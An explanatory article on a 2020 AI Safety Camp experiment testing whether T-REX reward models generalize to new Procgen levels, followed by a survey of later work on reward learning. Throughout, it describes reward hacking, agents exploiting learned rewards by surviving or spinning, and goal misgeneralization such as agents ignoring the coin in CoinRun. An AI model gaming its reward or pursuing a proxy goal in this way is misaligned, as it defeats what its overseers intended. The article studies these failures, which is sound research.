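# Anton Makiievskyi and the 2020 AI Safety Camp project on generalization in reward learning

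## The people, the camp and the question they asked

In 2020 Anton Makiievskyi, Liang Zhou and Max Chiswick studied whether a program that learns people's preferences from examples can apply them correctly in situations the examples did not cover. They worked as a team at AI Safety Camp, a program that brings newcomers to AI safety research together in small groups. They trained a program on recordings of video game play, ranked from worse to better, to learn which moments in a game deserve reward. They then tested what it had learned on levels absent from the recordings, with disappointing results. This account of the experiment is based on their working draft of July 2020, *Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning*, rather than the write-up the team published on Medium.

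Makiievskyi is a former professional poker player and an effective altruist, part of a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good. He appears to write on the Effective Altruism Forum as Mckiev, whose profile lists a poker career and a pledge to give away 10% of income. On Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, his page *Anton Makiievskyi* shows donations to three later editions of the camp and his one-word description of himself, "gambler". A player of that name came eighth in the 2011 World Series of Poker Main Event and won $1,010,015, according to Card Player's *Anton Makiievskyi Poker Results*. The magazine's *Meet The November Nine* reported that he was 21, came from Dnipropetrovsk in Ukraine, and had been playing part-time as a student. The tournament player, the forum user and the camp participant are probably the same man, but this is inferred from the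 names and the shared profession.

Chiswick had also been a professional poker player. In the podcast episode *AI, poker, and mind games, with Max Chiswick*, he told Patrick McKenzie that he played online for about five years after college and then studied poker AI for a master's degree at the Technion in Israel. He died in 2025, a few weeks after the interview.

AI Safety Camp had run three times in Europe when its organizers planned an edition for Toronto in early May 2020. The call for applications, *Apply for AI Safety Camp Toronto 2020*, invited early-career AI researchers and people hoping to switch into the field from elsewhere. Attendance was free. Normally a team first worked on its research proposal online and then met in person for ten intensive days. In 2020 those ten days went online as well, with 24 participants in six teams. The draft dates from July, so the three kept going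 for weeks after the event had ended. (The camp has since changed its format. For the 2026 edition, *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp* describes three months of online work on projects selected in advance.)

### Rewards that nobody can write down

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation (in a video game, the picture on the screen), chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. It chooses actions using a rule called its policy, which in this work is a neural network. Training adjusts the network to maximize the total reward over a whole game. Only the reward guides this process, so whoever writes the reward function, the rule that assigns the rewards, decides what the agent becomes good at.

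Some tasks come with a ready-made reward. Makiievskyi and colleagues mention CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole and earns +1 for every time step the pole stays upright, and blackjack, where the reward is whatever the agent wins or loses on each hand. Rewarding a simulated robot for doing a backflip, an example from the 2017 paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by Paul Christiano and colleagues, is harder. Someone would have to write a formula that defines a backflip in terms of angles, heights and speeds, and a mistake in the formula leaves a loophole. Researchers call exploiting such a loophole reward hacking. Makiievskyi's team gives the example of an agent that earns reward for cleaning up glass, whose best policy is to break as much glass as possible and then clean it up.

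One way around the problem is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function from a recording of someone doing the task well. But this requires someone who can do the task, and complex tasks can be difficult to demonstrate.

Reward learning relies on the fact that judging a behavior is often easier than performing it. Most people can tell which of two clumsy attempts looks more like a backflip, for example. A person compares short video clips, a network called the reward model learns from the comparisons to predict how much reward each situation should get, and an agent then trains on those predictions instead of a hand-written reward. The team compares this change to the history of spam filters, where programs that learn from messages already marked as spam do better than hand-written rules. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) presents the same two steps,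 learning the reward function and then training against it, as a general research direction for getting agents to behave as their users intend.

There is a gap to bridge here, because a comparison yields only a verdict (this clip is better than that one) while the agent needs numbers. The usual bridge is a formula for the probability that a person prefers one clip to another. Let R(A) be the sum of the reward model's predictions over every frame of clip A, and R(B) the same sum for clip B. Then:

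P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose the reward model gives clip A a total of 3 and clip B a total of 1. Then R(B) − R(A) is −2, exp(−2) is about 0.135, and the probability is 1/1.135, or about 0.88. If the two totals are equal, the probability is 0.5.

Training compares these probabilities with what people chose. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. If the person in the example picked A, the penalty is about 0.13 and the network barely changes. If the person picked B, which the network had given only a 12% chance, the penalty is about 2.13, and training pushes R(B) up and R(A) down much harder. After enough comparisons, the network can give every frame a numerical score, even though people supplied only comparisons.

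Only the difference between the totals enters the formula, so adding 5 to both leaves the probability at 0.88. Similarly, when two clips are equally long, adding a constant to every frame's reward doesn't change the probability, so comparisons between such clips cannot determine where zero lies. A reward model that gives 0 to a harmful event and +1 to an uneventful frame fits these comparisons exactly as well as one that gives −1 and 0. But agents trained on the two models could behave quite differently. The first model rewards every uneventful frame, so training favors staying alive for as long as possible, whether or not the agent gets anything done.

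### Why the team left Atari

In machine learning, a model generalizes if it performs well on cases that were not in its training data. Much of the earlier research on reinforcement learning could not measure this, because it used Atari games, which repeat the same levels in the same order. Makiievskyi and colleagues point out that an agent with a high score after long training may have memorized the levels without learning how to play. Researchers also routinely tested agents in the same environments they had trained them in. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* likened this to testing on the training set, a basic error elsewhere in machine learning.

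OpenAI's remedy was Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games whose levels come from an algorithm. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced it in 2019 in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. The algorithm decides each level's layout, its artwork, and where and when objects appear, and it can produce an almost unlimited number of levels. An experimenter can therefore train an agent on a limited set, say 500 levels, and test it on others from the same generator. The rules of the game stay the same, but an agent that has only memorized its 500 levels can't rely on that memory in the new ones.

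Cobbe and colleagues also rebuilt the Atari arrangement inside Procgen to find out how much it leaves undetected. Each run began at the same first level, the agent moved on only by completing a level, and any failure ended the run. In most of the games, the agents became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. When the researchers then put the levels in random order, the scores showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general. This is the paper's most striking result for interpreting older Atari scores, because the network and the training method worked properly and the problem had gone unnoticed only because of how the agents were tested.

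Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, for 200 million time steps each, and tested them on levels outside the set. With small sets, the agents overfit strongly in almost every game, doing well on the training levels and much worse on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, past a certain point, a larger training set also raised the score on the training levels themselves. Usually the reverse happens in machine learning, since more examples are harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the improvement to an implicit curriculum, in which practice on some levels helps with others.

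An earlier OpenAI study had found similar evidence in a single game, CoinRun, in which the agent has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the end of the level. OpenAI trained nine agents on the game. Those trained on fewer than 4,000 levels overfit substantially, and overfitting was still visible with 16,000. The best agent had an unlimited supply of levels and played about two million, each only once.

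These thresholds depend on the network and how it is trained. In the CoinRun study, a different network design generalized much better from the same levels, as did agents trained with some randomness in the environment. In Procgen, larger networks did better than small ones. The figures of 4,000 and 10,000 come from the small networks and training methods of that time, so they are a poor guide to what a present-day system would need. But they were current when the team was working in 2020, and they made it reasonable to doubt any method that had been shown to work only on Atari.

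### Two networks, two ways to fail

All of these results are about policies trained on the game's true reward, so the only question was whether the agents would also play well on new levels. Reward learning adds a network that learns the reward, and this network can fail on new levels independently of the policy. Makiievskyi and colleagues wanted to know whether existing reward learning methods generalize, and that question has two parts.

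Does the policy generalize? To find out, an experimenter lets the trained agent play unfamiliar levels and reads off the score.

Testing whether the reward model generalizes doesn't require training a new agent. The experimenter runs the reward model on recordings of play from levels that weren't used to train it, then compares its predictions with the rewards the game actually gave. Games suit this test because they provide a reward for each frame, which the experimenter can hide while the reward model learns from rankings and then use to check its predictions. A real backflip comes with no such rewards, which is why a reward has to be learned in the first place and also why a failure would be harder to spot.

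It matters whether the reward model or the policy has failed. A reward model might memorize the scenery in the best recordings and predict high reward wherever similar scenery appears. An agent trained on those predictions would learn to seek out that scenery, and if its policy generalized well, it would do the same on new levels. Practicing on ten thousand more levels, which Cobbe and colleagues found cures overfitting in policies, would not help this agent. An agent with an accurate reward model but a policy overfitted to 100 levels would also score badly on a new level, so the score alone does not show which network failed.

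A reward model could closely match the true rewards on recordings of other people's play, even on new levels, and still result in bad play when an agent trains on it. During training, the agent gets into situations that no recording contains, and the reward model has to score those too. Training then favors whatever gets a high prediction, even if the prediction is too high by mistake. A full test therefore needs to check the reward model's predictions on unfamiliar levels, then train an agent on them and look at how it plays.

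Before the experiment, there was a decent case for optimism about the reward model, because recognizing a reward may well be simpler than earning one. In a game about eating fruit, a piece of fruit is worth the same wherever the level generator puts it, and a network can learn to detect fruit being eaten without learning how to steer toward it. The case for pessimism was mostly about data. The Procgen agents trained for 200 million steps with a reward for each step, and in some games they still needed thousands of levels. T-REX, the 2019 method the team chose, had reached its results from just 12 ranked demonstrations.

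## The 2020 experiment on four video games

This account follows a July 2020 draft that the team had not finished. Makiievskyi and colleagues left notes to themselves where plots and recordings were to go. They describe their results in words, with almost no numbers, so the direction of a finding is usually clear but its size is not.

### How T-REX works

The team chose T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), a method Brown, Goo and colleagues presented in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). Earlier inverse reinforcement learning methods look for a reward function under which the demonstrator plays almost perfectly, so an agent trained on that reward plays about as well as the demonstrator. T-REX instead looks for a reward function that explains why some demonstrations rank above others. An agent that maximizes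 this reward can, in principle, play better than in any of the demonstrations.

A dozen ranked demonstrations contain only 66 pairs, far too few to train a neural network that takes images as input. T-REX gets more pairs by picking two demonstrations at random, taking a snippet of the same length from each, and labeling the snippet from the higher-ranked demonstration as better. The reward model then trains on these labels with the preference formula. For most Atari games, Brown and colleagues trained on 6,000 such pairs, with snippets of 50 to 100 observations. They blacked out the score and the number of lives on the screen so that the network couldn't use them.

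Many of the labels are wrong. The best demonstration may include 50 uneventful steps and the worst may include a lucky streak, but T-REX still labels the uneventful snippet as better. Brown and colleagues accepted these errors to get thousands of examples.

For the Atari games, Brown and colleagues also required the snippet from the better demonstration to start no earlier than the snippet from the worse one. This worked better than choosing both starting points freely. They thought the rule probably helped by removing misleading pairs, in which a late stretch of a bad game is compared with the opening of a good one. They also thought it encouraged rewards that rise as the game progresses.

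Finally, an agent trains on the predicted rewards using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Brown and colleagues first passed each prediction through a sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With 12 demonstrations per game, their agents beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games, all except Hero, where the agent scored zero. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 and the agent averaged 221.

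### The team's design

T-REX appealed to the team because its code was public and because it doesn't need a person to keep answering questions during training. They rewrote its core to work with Procgen. After playing the games themselves, they picked four that differed in gameplay and rewards, which Cobbe and colleagues describe as follows:

- Coinrun is the coin-collecting game from OpenAI's earlier study. The coin is at the far right of the level.
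- In Fruitbot, a robot steers through gaps in walls and collects fruit. About half of the objects are not fruit, and picking one of those up costs more than a piece of fruit earns. Reaching the end of the level brings a large bonus.
- Starpilot is a shooter in which every enemy fires straight at the player.
- In Bigfish, a small fish grows by eating smaller fish, and the game ends if it touches a larger one.

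The team trained agents on the true rewards of these games with PPO and saved copies of the policies during training to get players of every skill level from beginner upward. For each game they recorded 2,000 demonstrations, each on a different level and played by a randomly chosen saved policy. They used 1,500 for training and 500 for testing. The demonstrations were ranked by the total reward each had earned in the game, without human judgment.

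In each run, the team trained a reward model on a random sample of 9, 12, 15, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 demonstrations. They did five runs at each size, or 45 for a complete set. They expected the small samples to cause overfitting and the large ones to help the network learn finer distinctions.

### Scoring a reward model

Training an agent on every reward model, 45 for each of four games, would have taken about 540 hours on a graphics processor. This is based on Cobbe and colleagues' estimate that one Procgen agent takes about three hours to train even at the easy setting. The team therefore relied mainly on two scores they could compute from recordings.

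One score was the correlation between predicted and true rewards. They used both Pearson's version, which measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and Spearman's, which compares only the order. The other was accuracy, the share of snippet pairs for which the reward model picked the snippet from the demonstration with the higher total reward. Random guessing would get about half right.

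Accuracy has a weakness because it relies on the same noisy labels as T-REX's training. A reward model that correctly preferred the lucky streak in a bad game would be marked wrong. Correlation can mislead because two reward functions can differ at nearly every step and still lead to the same behavior. Suppose one gives a point for reaching a goal, and the other gives the same point plus a small reward for each step toward the goal and an equal penalty for each step away. The extra rewards and penalties from a detour cancel out, so the best route is the same under both, but their step-by-step correlation could be low.

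Researchers call such an addition potential shaping. It has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s and s′ are the situations before and after a step, and Φ is any numerical rating of situations. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number of at most 1 that sets how much future rewards count.

Adam Gleave, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, was working on a metric that ignores shaping. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, named it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. EPIC converts both reward functions to a standard form in which any shaping cancels out. It then takes the Pearson correlation, ρ, over a broad collection of possible steps in the environment and turns it into a distance:

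D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Two reward functions that differ only in shaping and scale have a distance of 0. The distance is about 0.71 for unrelated functions and 1 for exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues also explained why training an agent is an unreliable way to judge a reward. The agent may score badly because of its policy rather than the reward, or score well despite a wrong reward. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B third. The agent will still go to A, so nobody will notice the mistake until A becomes unreachable and the agent heads for C. In their maze experiment, a reward learned from preferences had an EPIC distance of about 0.07 from the true reward. Agents trained on it did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, even after the researchers moved the maze's wall.

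This was close to what the team needed. Gleave sent them his working paper and code, and they spent a few days trying to fit EPIC into their own system without success. They wondered whether their training objective, a variation on accuracy, was not good enough.

EPIC would not have settled everything, because its result depends on which steps are used in the comparison. Gleave and colleagues built a reward with a false goal in a rarely visited spot. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 when the steps came from random play, but 0.397 when they mixed in steps from an expert. *STARC* (2023) later proved that a small EPIC distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the available reward.

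### Results

The reward models had learned something, but their scores disappointed the team. Accuracy was decent, but the correlations were "a mess". Some were strongly negative, which means that the reward model tended to predict less reward where the game gave more. The team also trained a few new agents on the learned rewards, and they played very poorly. Makiievskyi and colleagues did not record whether 1,000 demonstrations worked better than 12, although they had used nine sample sizes to make that comparison.

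Early on, they tried replacing each predicted reward with its absolute value. This removed some of the negative correlations, but they found little justification for it and dropped it.

A reward model can have both decent accuracy and a negative correlation. It can score well on accuracy by using any feature that separates recordings of good play from recordings of bad play, and the game may not reward that feature.

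### A clock in place of a reward

The team found a likely candidate for this feature when they plotted the reward models' predictions over sample demonstrations. The models predicted negative rewards at the start of a level and gradually higher ones later, a pattern the team called a "U" shape. They concluded that the network was "barely learning anything about the environment", and that giving more reward to later time steps could explain its performance.

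For example, suppose a reward model gives the frame at time step t a reward of 0.001 × t and ignores everything else in the picture. A 50-step snippet starting at step 300 gets a total of 16.225, and one starting at step 100 gets 6.225. The difference is 10 points, so the preference formula gives a probability of about 0.99995 that the later snippet is better. If the later snippet did come from the better demonstration, this prediction fits the label almost perfectly, even though the network did not need to recognize any fruit to make it.

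Subtracting 0.25 from the reward of every frame changes the totals to 3.725 and −6.275 but leaves the difference at 10. The predictions are then negative until step 250 and positive afterward, so their running total falls and then rises, which is probably where the team's "U" came from.

T-REX's timing rule makes this shortcut possible. If the better snippet never starts earlier than the worse one, a reward that rises with time ranks every training pair correctly, apart from ties. Makiievskyi and colleagues did not record whether they kept the rule. Even without it, later snippets tend to come from better demonstrations in any game where better players last longer. For example, if a good demonstration lasts 400 steps and a bad one lasts 100, a 50-step snippet cut at random from the good one will start later than one cut at random from the bad one about 93% of the time.

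Such a reward gives an agent no incentive to collect fruit. With 0.001 × t per frame, surviving for 500 steps earns about 125 points and surviving for 1,000 earns about 500, whatever the robot picks up. The version that starts out negative could be even worse, because it could favor a quick death early in training. An agent that dies at step 250 collects about −31 points, while one that dies immediately loses almost nothing. The sigmoid in the original T-REX prevents this by making every reward positive. It is unclear whether the team used it in training, so the incentive to die quickly is only a possible reason for the poor play.

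It is harder to explain how the network could estimate the time elapsed on levels it had never seen. The team's main hypothesis was that it used the backgrounds, since Procgen uses the same fixed set in training and test levels. This explanation is incomplete. Recognizing a background might identify the type of level, but it would show how far the player had got only if the visible part changed along the way. Some games offer other clues to the time. In Bigfish, the player's fish grows as it eats, so its size roughly indicates the time elapsed on any level. The team wanted to remove the backgrounds and see whether the "U" disappeared, but had not yet found a way. The software's instructions, *Procgen Benchmark*, now list a setting that turns every background black, though it may not have existed in July 2020.

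Makiievskyi and colleagues came to suspect the original T-REX results as well. They saw little sign in them that agents had learned anything beyond surviving longer, which in many Atari games raises the score anyway. Brown and colleagues had themselves reported that their Pong reward model ended up preferring longer games. Three of the four T-REX researchers had also tested the idea directly in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), which introduced a successor called D-REX. They trained agents on a flat reward of +1 for every time step and compared the scores:

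| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | +1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,583.5 |
| Breakout | 59 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 134 | 247.9 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,543.8 | 17,073.8 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,122.5 | 624 |

In three of the seven games, a reward containing no information about the game was enough to beat the best demonstration. Beating the demonstrator on Atari is therefore weaker evidence of a good reward model than it appears. But the team's suspicion was overstated. In Enduro and Seaquest, an agent can stay in the game indefinitely by doing nothing, so it learned nothing useful from the flat reward. T-REX averaged 587 and 747 points in those two games, better than its best demonstrations, so it must have learned more than survival.

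An exploit found in a later version of T-REX is closer to what the team feared. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) describes a method that produces many candidate reward functions. In Beam Rider, an agent that never did anything scored 0 points. The candidates' average prediction for its total reward was still 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four agents partially trained on the game's true reward, because it stayed in the game for 99,994 steps until the emulator timed out. The predictions for this agent varied wildly, and their fifth percentile was −1,557, which would have given a cautious user a warning that the team's reward models, with only a single prediction, did not provide.

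### Better labels and missing penalties

To find the source of the trouble, the team trained the reward model with the true reward of each snippet instead of the reward of the whole demonstration it came from. Performance became much better in various games. This is the most useful result in the draft because it suggests that the network could learn from Procgen's images and that much of the problem lay in T-REX's labels. With true snippet rewards, an uneventful late snippet from a good game no longer ranks above a snippet from a bad game in which the agent collects a lot of fruit, so elapsed time is a less useful shortcut. The team couldn't use this as a fix, because T-REX is meant for tasks without a reward function.

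One failure remained even then. The team plotted the running total of predicted rewards in Fruitbot against the true total. Both rose whenever the robot picked up fruit, but when it picked up something else, only the true total dropped.

The team's first explanation was that trained agents avoid these objects, so the recordings contain many near misses, which don't affect the score, and few penalties. The network would then learn that fruit is good and everything else is neutral. This explanation didn't satisfy them, because they had deliberately included bad players and a fair number of those recordings contained penalties. Adding more low-quality demonstrations didn't help in preliminary tests. They also couldn't rule out a bug.

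The lack of negative predictions for penalties doesn't prove that the network ignored them, because comparisons between equally long snippets don't determine which reward counts as zero. A better check is whether the network predicted lower rewards for penalties than for uneventful frames, but the draft gives no figures on that.

### Did the reward model fail to generalize?

Makiievskyi and colleagues suggested that perhaps the reward model could not adapt to procedurally generated levels, which would have answered their original question. Their results don't establish this. To show that a reward model fails to generalize, researchers need one that works on its training levels but fails on new ones. A model that only tracks time ignores fruit on both. This model may never have learned the reward, so testing it can't show whether learned rewards generalize. If anything, its time-tracking generalized,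 since the team believed the network was somehow distinguishing early steps from late ones on test levels too.

The team planned the right experiment to separate the possible explanations. They built fixed sequences of Procgen levels that imitated Atari, much as Cobbe and colleagues had done to test policies, and planned to compare how T-REX did on these and on varied levels. If it had succeeded on the fixed sequences but failed on the varied levels, that would have pointed to generalization, while failure on both would have pointed to T-REX, the games or the code. As of July they had no solid results. The draft also doesn't compare scores on the training demonstrations with scores on the 500 test demonstrations, a first check that would have taken less work.

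Varied levels also make learning harder for T-REX in a way that has little to do with unseen levels. Every demonstration came from its own level, and Cobbe and colleagues note that Procgen levels vary a lot in difficulty. A mediocre player on an easy level could outscore a good one on a hard level, and T-REX would then learn from a ranking that partly reflected luck. Recording several players on each level and ranking them only against each other would have avoided this.

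By July the team doubted that continuing with T-REX would be productive. They proposed going back to the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues and a 2018 extension of it by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, although less working code was available and they would probably have to write much of it themselves. They also wanted to run the same tests in other environments, including Atari. The team seem to have got further with these methods, because they say in their code repository's description that they investigated two reward learning architectures. The draft contains results only for T-REX.

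## Later experiments on learned rewards and learned goals

At the next AI Safety Camp, another team used Procgen to study a different failure. Their agents could get through levels they had never seen, but pursued the wrong goal in them. The agents had trained on the true reward, so the failure could not come from a faulty reward model. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. The team took the name "goal misgeneralization" from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who advised them.

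### A coin in the wrong place

The only reward in CoinRun is 10 points for touching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable spot. The agents still got past the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

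A shortage of training levels can't explain the agents' behavior, because they trained on ten times as many levels as Cobbe and colleagues had needed to close the gap in performance between training levels and new ones. Running right earned as much reward as going for the coin on every training level, so training favored neither goal.

Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and moving it in more levels reduced it further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with the coin somewhere in only the rightmost 20% of the level could later find it anywhere.

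The agents might have been heading for the wall rather than simply running right, so Langosco and colleagues let them pass through it. Agents reached the wall 114 times, and each time they went through and kept moving right. PPO also trains a critic, a second network that estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them across 950 images. The policy and the critic had thus learned different wrong goals from the same correct reward.

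The team found similar behavior in other games. When agents that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they chose the gem 89% of the time. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests and trained on levels where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, they went out of their way to collect keys they didn't need.

### The same game, but a different network

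The two camp projects used the same game, but in 2020 the reward model was wrong, apparently because it tracked elapsed time. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of failure reward confusion. Langosco's agents already received the true reward, so a perfect reward model would not have helped them.

Langosco and colleagues tested policies, so their results can't show whether T-REX's reward models generalized. They show that a policy can still rely on a shortcut after training on 100,000 varied levels, which makes the 2020 team's explanation more plausible. They also expose a gap in the 2020 tests. If all the CoinRun test recordings came from ordinary levels, with the coin at the far right, a reward model that rewarded reaching the wall would have passed those tests. Although testing on new levels from the same generator can detect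 memorization, it can't detect a shortcut that works on every level the generator makes.

The scoring rule is another reason to doubt that CoinRun suited T-REX. A run earns either 10 points or nothing, so ranking the recordings by total reward divides them into only two groups and cannot show that one successful run was better than another.

Chiswick is a documented link between the projects, but there is no evidence that the first led to the second. Langosco and colleagues thank him for help adapting the code that trained their agents, and name him among the organizers of the camp that brought them together. Their paper does not cite the 2020 experiment, and according to its list of contributions, Lee Sharkey suggested Procgen and came up with the CoinRun test.

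### What reward models respond to

Months after the 2020 draft, Gleave, who had shared his EPIC code with Makiievskyi's team, co-wrote *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020), which examined how reward models make their predictions. The researchers trained reward models directly on the true reward of each step, a much easier task than learning from T-REX's noisy comparisons. They measured which parts of the image affected the prediction, guessed the rule behind it and tested the guess with edited images.

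A reward model for a simple grid game, in which the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square, had learned to predict 1 whenever no goal was visible. This works because the agent covers the goal when it gets there. When the researchers deleted the goal from the picture, the model predicted a reward of nearly 1 even though the agent had not reached the goal.

Policies trained on this wrong rule still did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward, even after the researchers added a second goal. In the new game, the reward model predicted about 0 at a goal and slightly negative rewards elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best option. Michaud and colleagues note that the same model would fail badly in a game with an object that removes all the goals, because it would reward the agent for going to that object.

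In the Atari game Seaquest, the reward model relied mostly on the score display, which changes as soon as the agent earns a point. Hiding the display made the model's predictions much noisier. An agent trained on these noisier predictions still scored 540, compared with 712 when the display was visible. Agents trained on the true reward scored 934 with the display hidden and 1,746 with it visible.

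These experiments test both the reward model and the policy. Wrong predictions can still train good policies, so the 2020 agents' poor play is stronger evidence against their reward models than the poor correlations are. Better labels do not guarantee that a reward model learns the right rule. The team's reward models improved when they learned from the true reward of each snippet, but some of Michaud's learned a shortcut even though they were trained on the true reward of every step. The team could also have used edited images to test its main hypothesis directly, by putting a background typical of late frames behind an early frame and checking whether the predicted reward rose.

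Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, asked how good a reward model can look on recordings while still being useless for training. One of them was Daniel Brown, the first author of T-REX. They used simulated robots and 52,326 pairs of recordings, labeled correctly according to the true reward. They then trained one set of agents on the learned reward and another on the true one:

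| Task | Correct on unseen pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Fast movement had been slightly more common in the good recordings, so the reward model gave it a small bonus, and the agent earned far more of it than the movements in any recording did. In the feeding task, the spoon approached from in front of the face in nearly all the recordings. The reward model gave more reward for moving the spoon further in that direction, even past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

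Tien and colleagues then used the learned reward to score both sets of agents. In the reaching task, the spinning agents scored 45.0 and the agents trained on the true reward scored 3.4. PPO or a similar algorithm had therefore optimized the learned reward successfully, and the fault lay in the reward itself. Makiievskyi's team could have run the same check on their own agents that played poorly, without training anything new.

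The results fit the 2020 project's combination of decent accuracy and bad play, and they make label errors a more likely cause. When Tien and colleagues simulated a person who mislabeled fewer than 3% of pairs, accuracy stayed high but the agents did much worse. T-REX's labels probably contain many more errors than that. The team might not have detected the problem with EPIC. One of Tien's larger reward models had an EPIC distance of 0.21 from the true reward in situations like those it was trained on. In the situations that the new agent got into, the distance was 0.71, about what EPIC gives for two unrelated rewards.

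### Training a second agent

In T-REX, the reward model is complete before any agent trains on it. In the 2017 method that Makiievskyi's team wanted to try next, the reward model and the agent train together, because people keep comparing clips of the agent's latest play. McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) asked in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* whether a new agent could learn from scratch with a reward model trained this way. They froze the reward model, trained a new agent on it and measured that agent's true reward.

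McKinney and colleagues ran their main test on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons, while the first agent's training varied, up to 8 million time steps. For each amount of training, they produced ten reward models and trained five new agents on each. The more training the first agent had, the better it ran and the worse the new agents ran. Their explanation is that a skilled first agent produces mostly clips of good running, so the reward model learns little about bad running, which is all a new agent does at first.

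They also built a small grid world with two rooms, where the agent earns reward by staying in the inner one. The first agent rarely visited the outer room, so the reward model had little data about it and sometimes wrongly predicted high rewards there. Some new agents earned almost no true reward. Averaging the predictions of five reward models reduced these errors, and every new agent then did at least as well as the first.

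By this standard, the 2020 team set themselves the harder test, because every agent trained with T-REX is a new agent. Switching methods might have produced better play without a better reward model. A lack of beginner play is a less likely cause of their trouble, because they deliberately recorded players of every skill level. They could also have averaged the five reward models they had for each training set size, but this would not have removed a shortcut that all five shared.

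A more recent version of the retraining test had better results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with a flawed reward function and corrects it using feedback. New agents trained on the corrected rewards were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, blood glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose simulation, the new agent performed worse when it trained for much longer than the agents used during the repair.

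### Reward models for language models

By 2023, researchers were asking the same questions about reward models for text. In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested reward models that predict which of two responses better follows an instruction. They trained each model on one kind of instruction and tested it on another, using 69 pairings. They did not train an agent on the predictions, so the experiment tested only the reward model.

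In one test, a reward model based on the language model LLaMA-30B and trained only on Python programming problems chose the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. But the researchers also designed pairings to expose shortcuts. In one, the instruction forbids something and mentions that the responder would get $100 for doing it anyway. The reward models often preferred the disobedient response.

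Across all 69 pairings, the LLaMA-30B reward models were right 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They agreed 70% of the time with a crude rule that picks whichever response is more predictable to the original language model. Clymer and colleagues doubted that predictability itself was the shortcut and thought the models might instead favor a helpful or agreeable persona common in internet text. Larger models did better on the ordinary pairings but not, on average, on the ones designed to expose shortcuts. On six of the 15 hardest pairings, the best of seven training methods was close to chance or worse.

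The history result, like CoinRun, suggests that a high score on new material can come from a shortcut that still works there. The 2020 team's plan to remove the backgrounds was closer to the test needed to detect such a shortcut.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work gives more reason to distrust accuracy, one of the 2020 team's two main scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) tested reward models for language models and the policies trained on them. Policies improved more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model than with less accurate ones when the accurate model's rewards varied little between responses. Such a model ranks every pair of responses correctly, but its rewards differ too little for the policy to learn much.

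*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared how reward models ranked on three benchmarks of individual users' preferences with how they ranked by the results of PPO training. The rank correlations were 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. However, *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a high correlation between its own scores and later performance. Decent accuracy in 2020 was weak evidence of a good reward model, but accuracy can still be informative.

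*Divergent Paths* (2026) tests how well a reward model generalizes to new agents and new tasks. The model rates records of runs by language-model agents. Its performance is measured as the chance that it rates a random successful run above a random failed one, so guessing would score 0.5. With familiar agents and tasks, it scored about 0.86. On runs by an unfamiliar agent, it averaged 0.795 after training on one other agent and 0.835 after training on two. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the model did no better than a network without this training, however many benchmarks it had trained on.

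Variety among players therefore helped with new players, but the same was not true of tasks. The test by Makiievskyi's team required much less generalization, because only the levels in the recordings were new. This makes their result look more like a failure to learn the reward than a failure to generalize.

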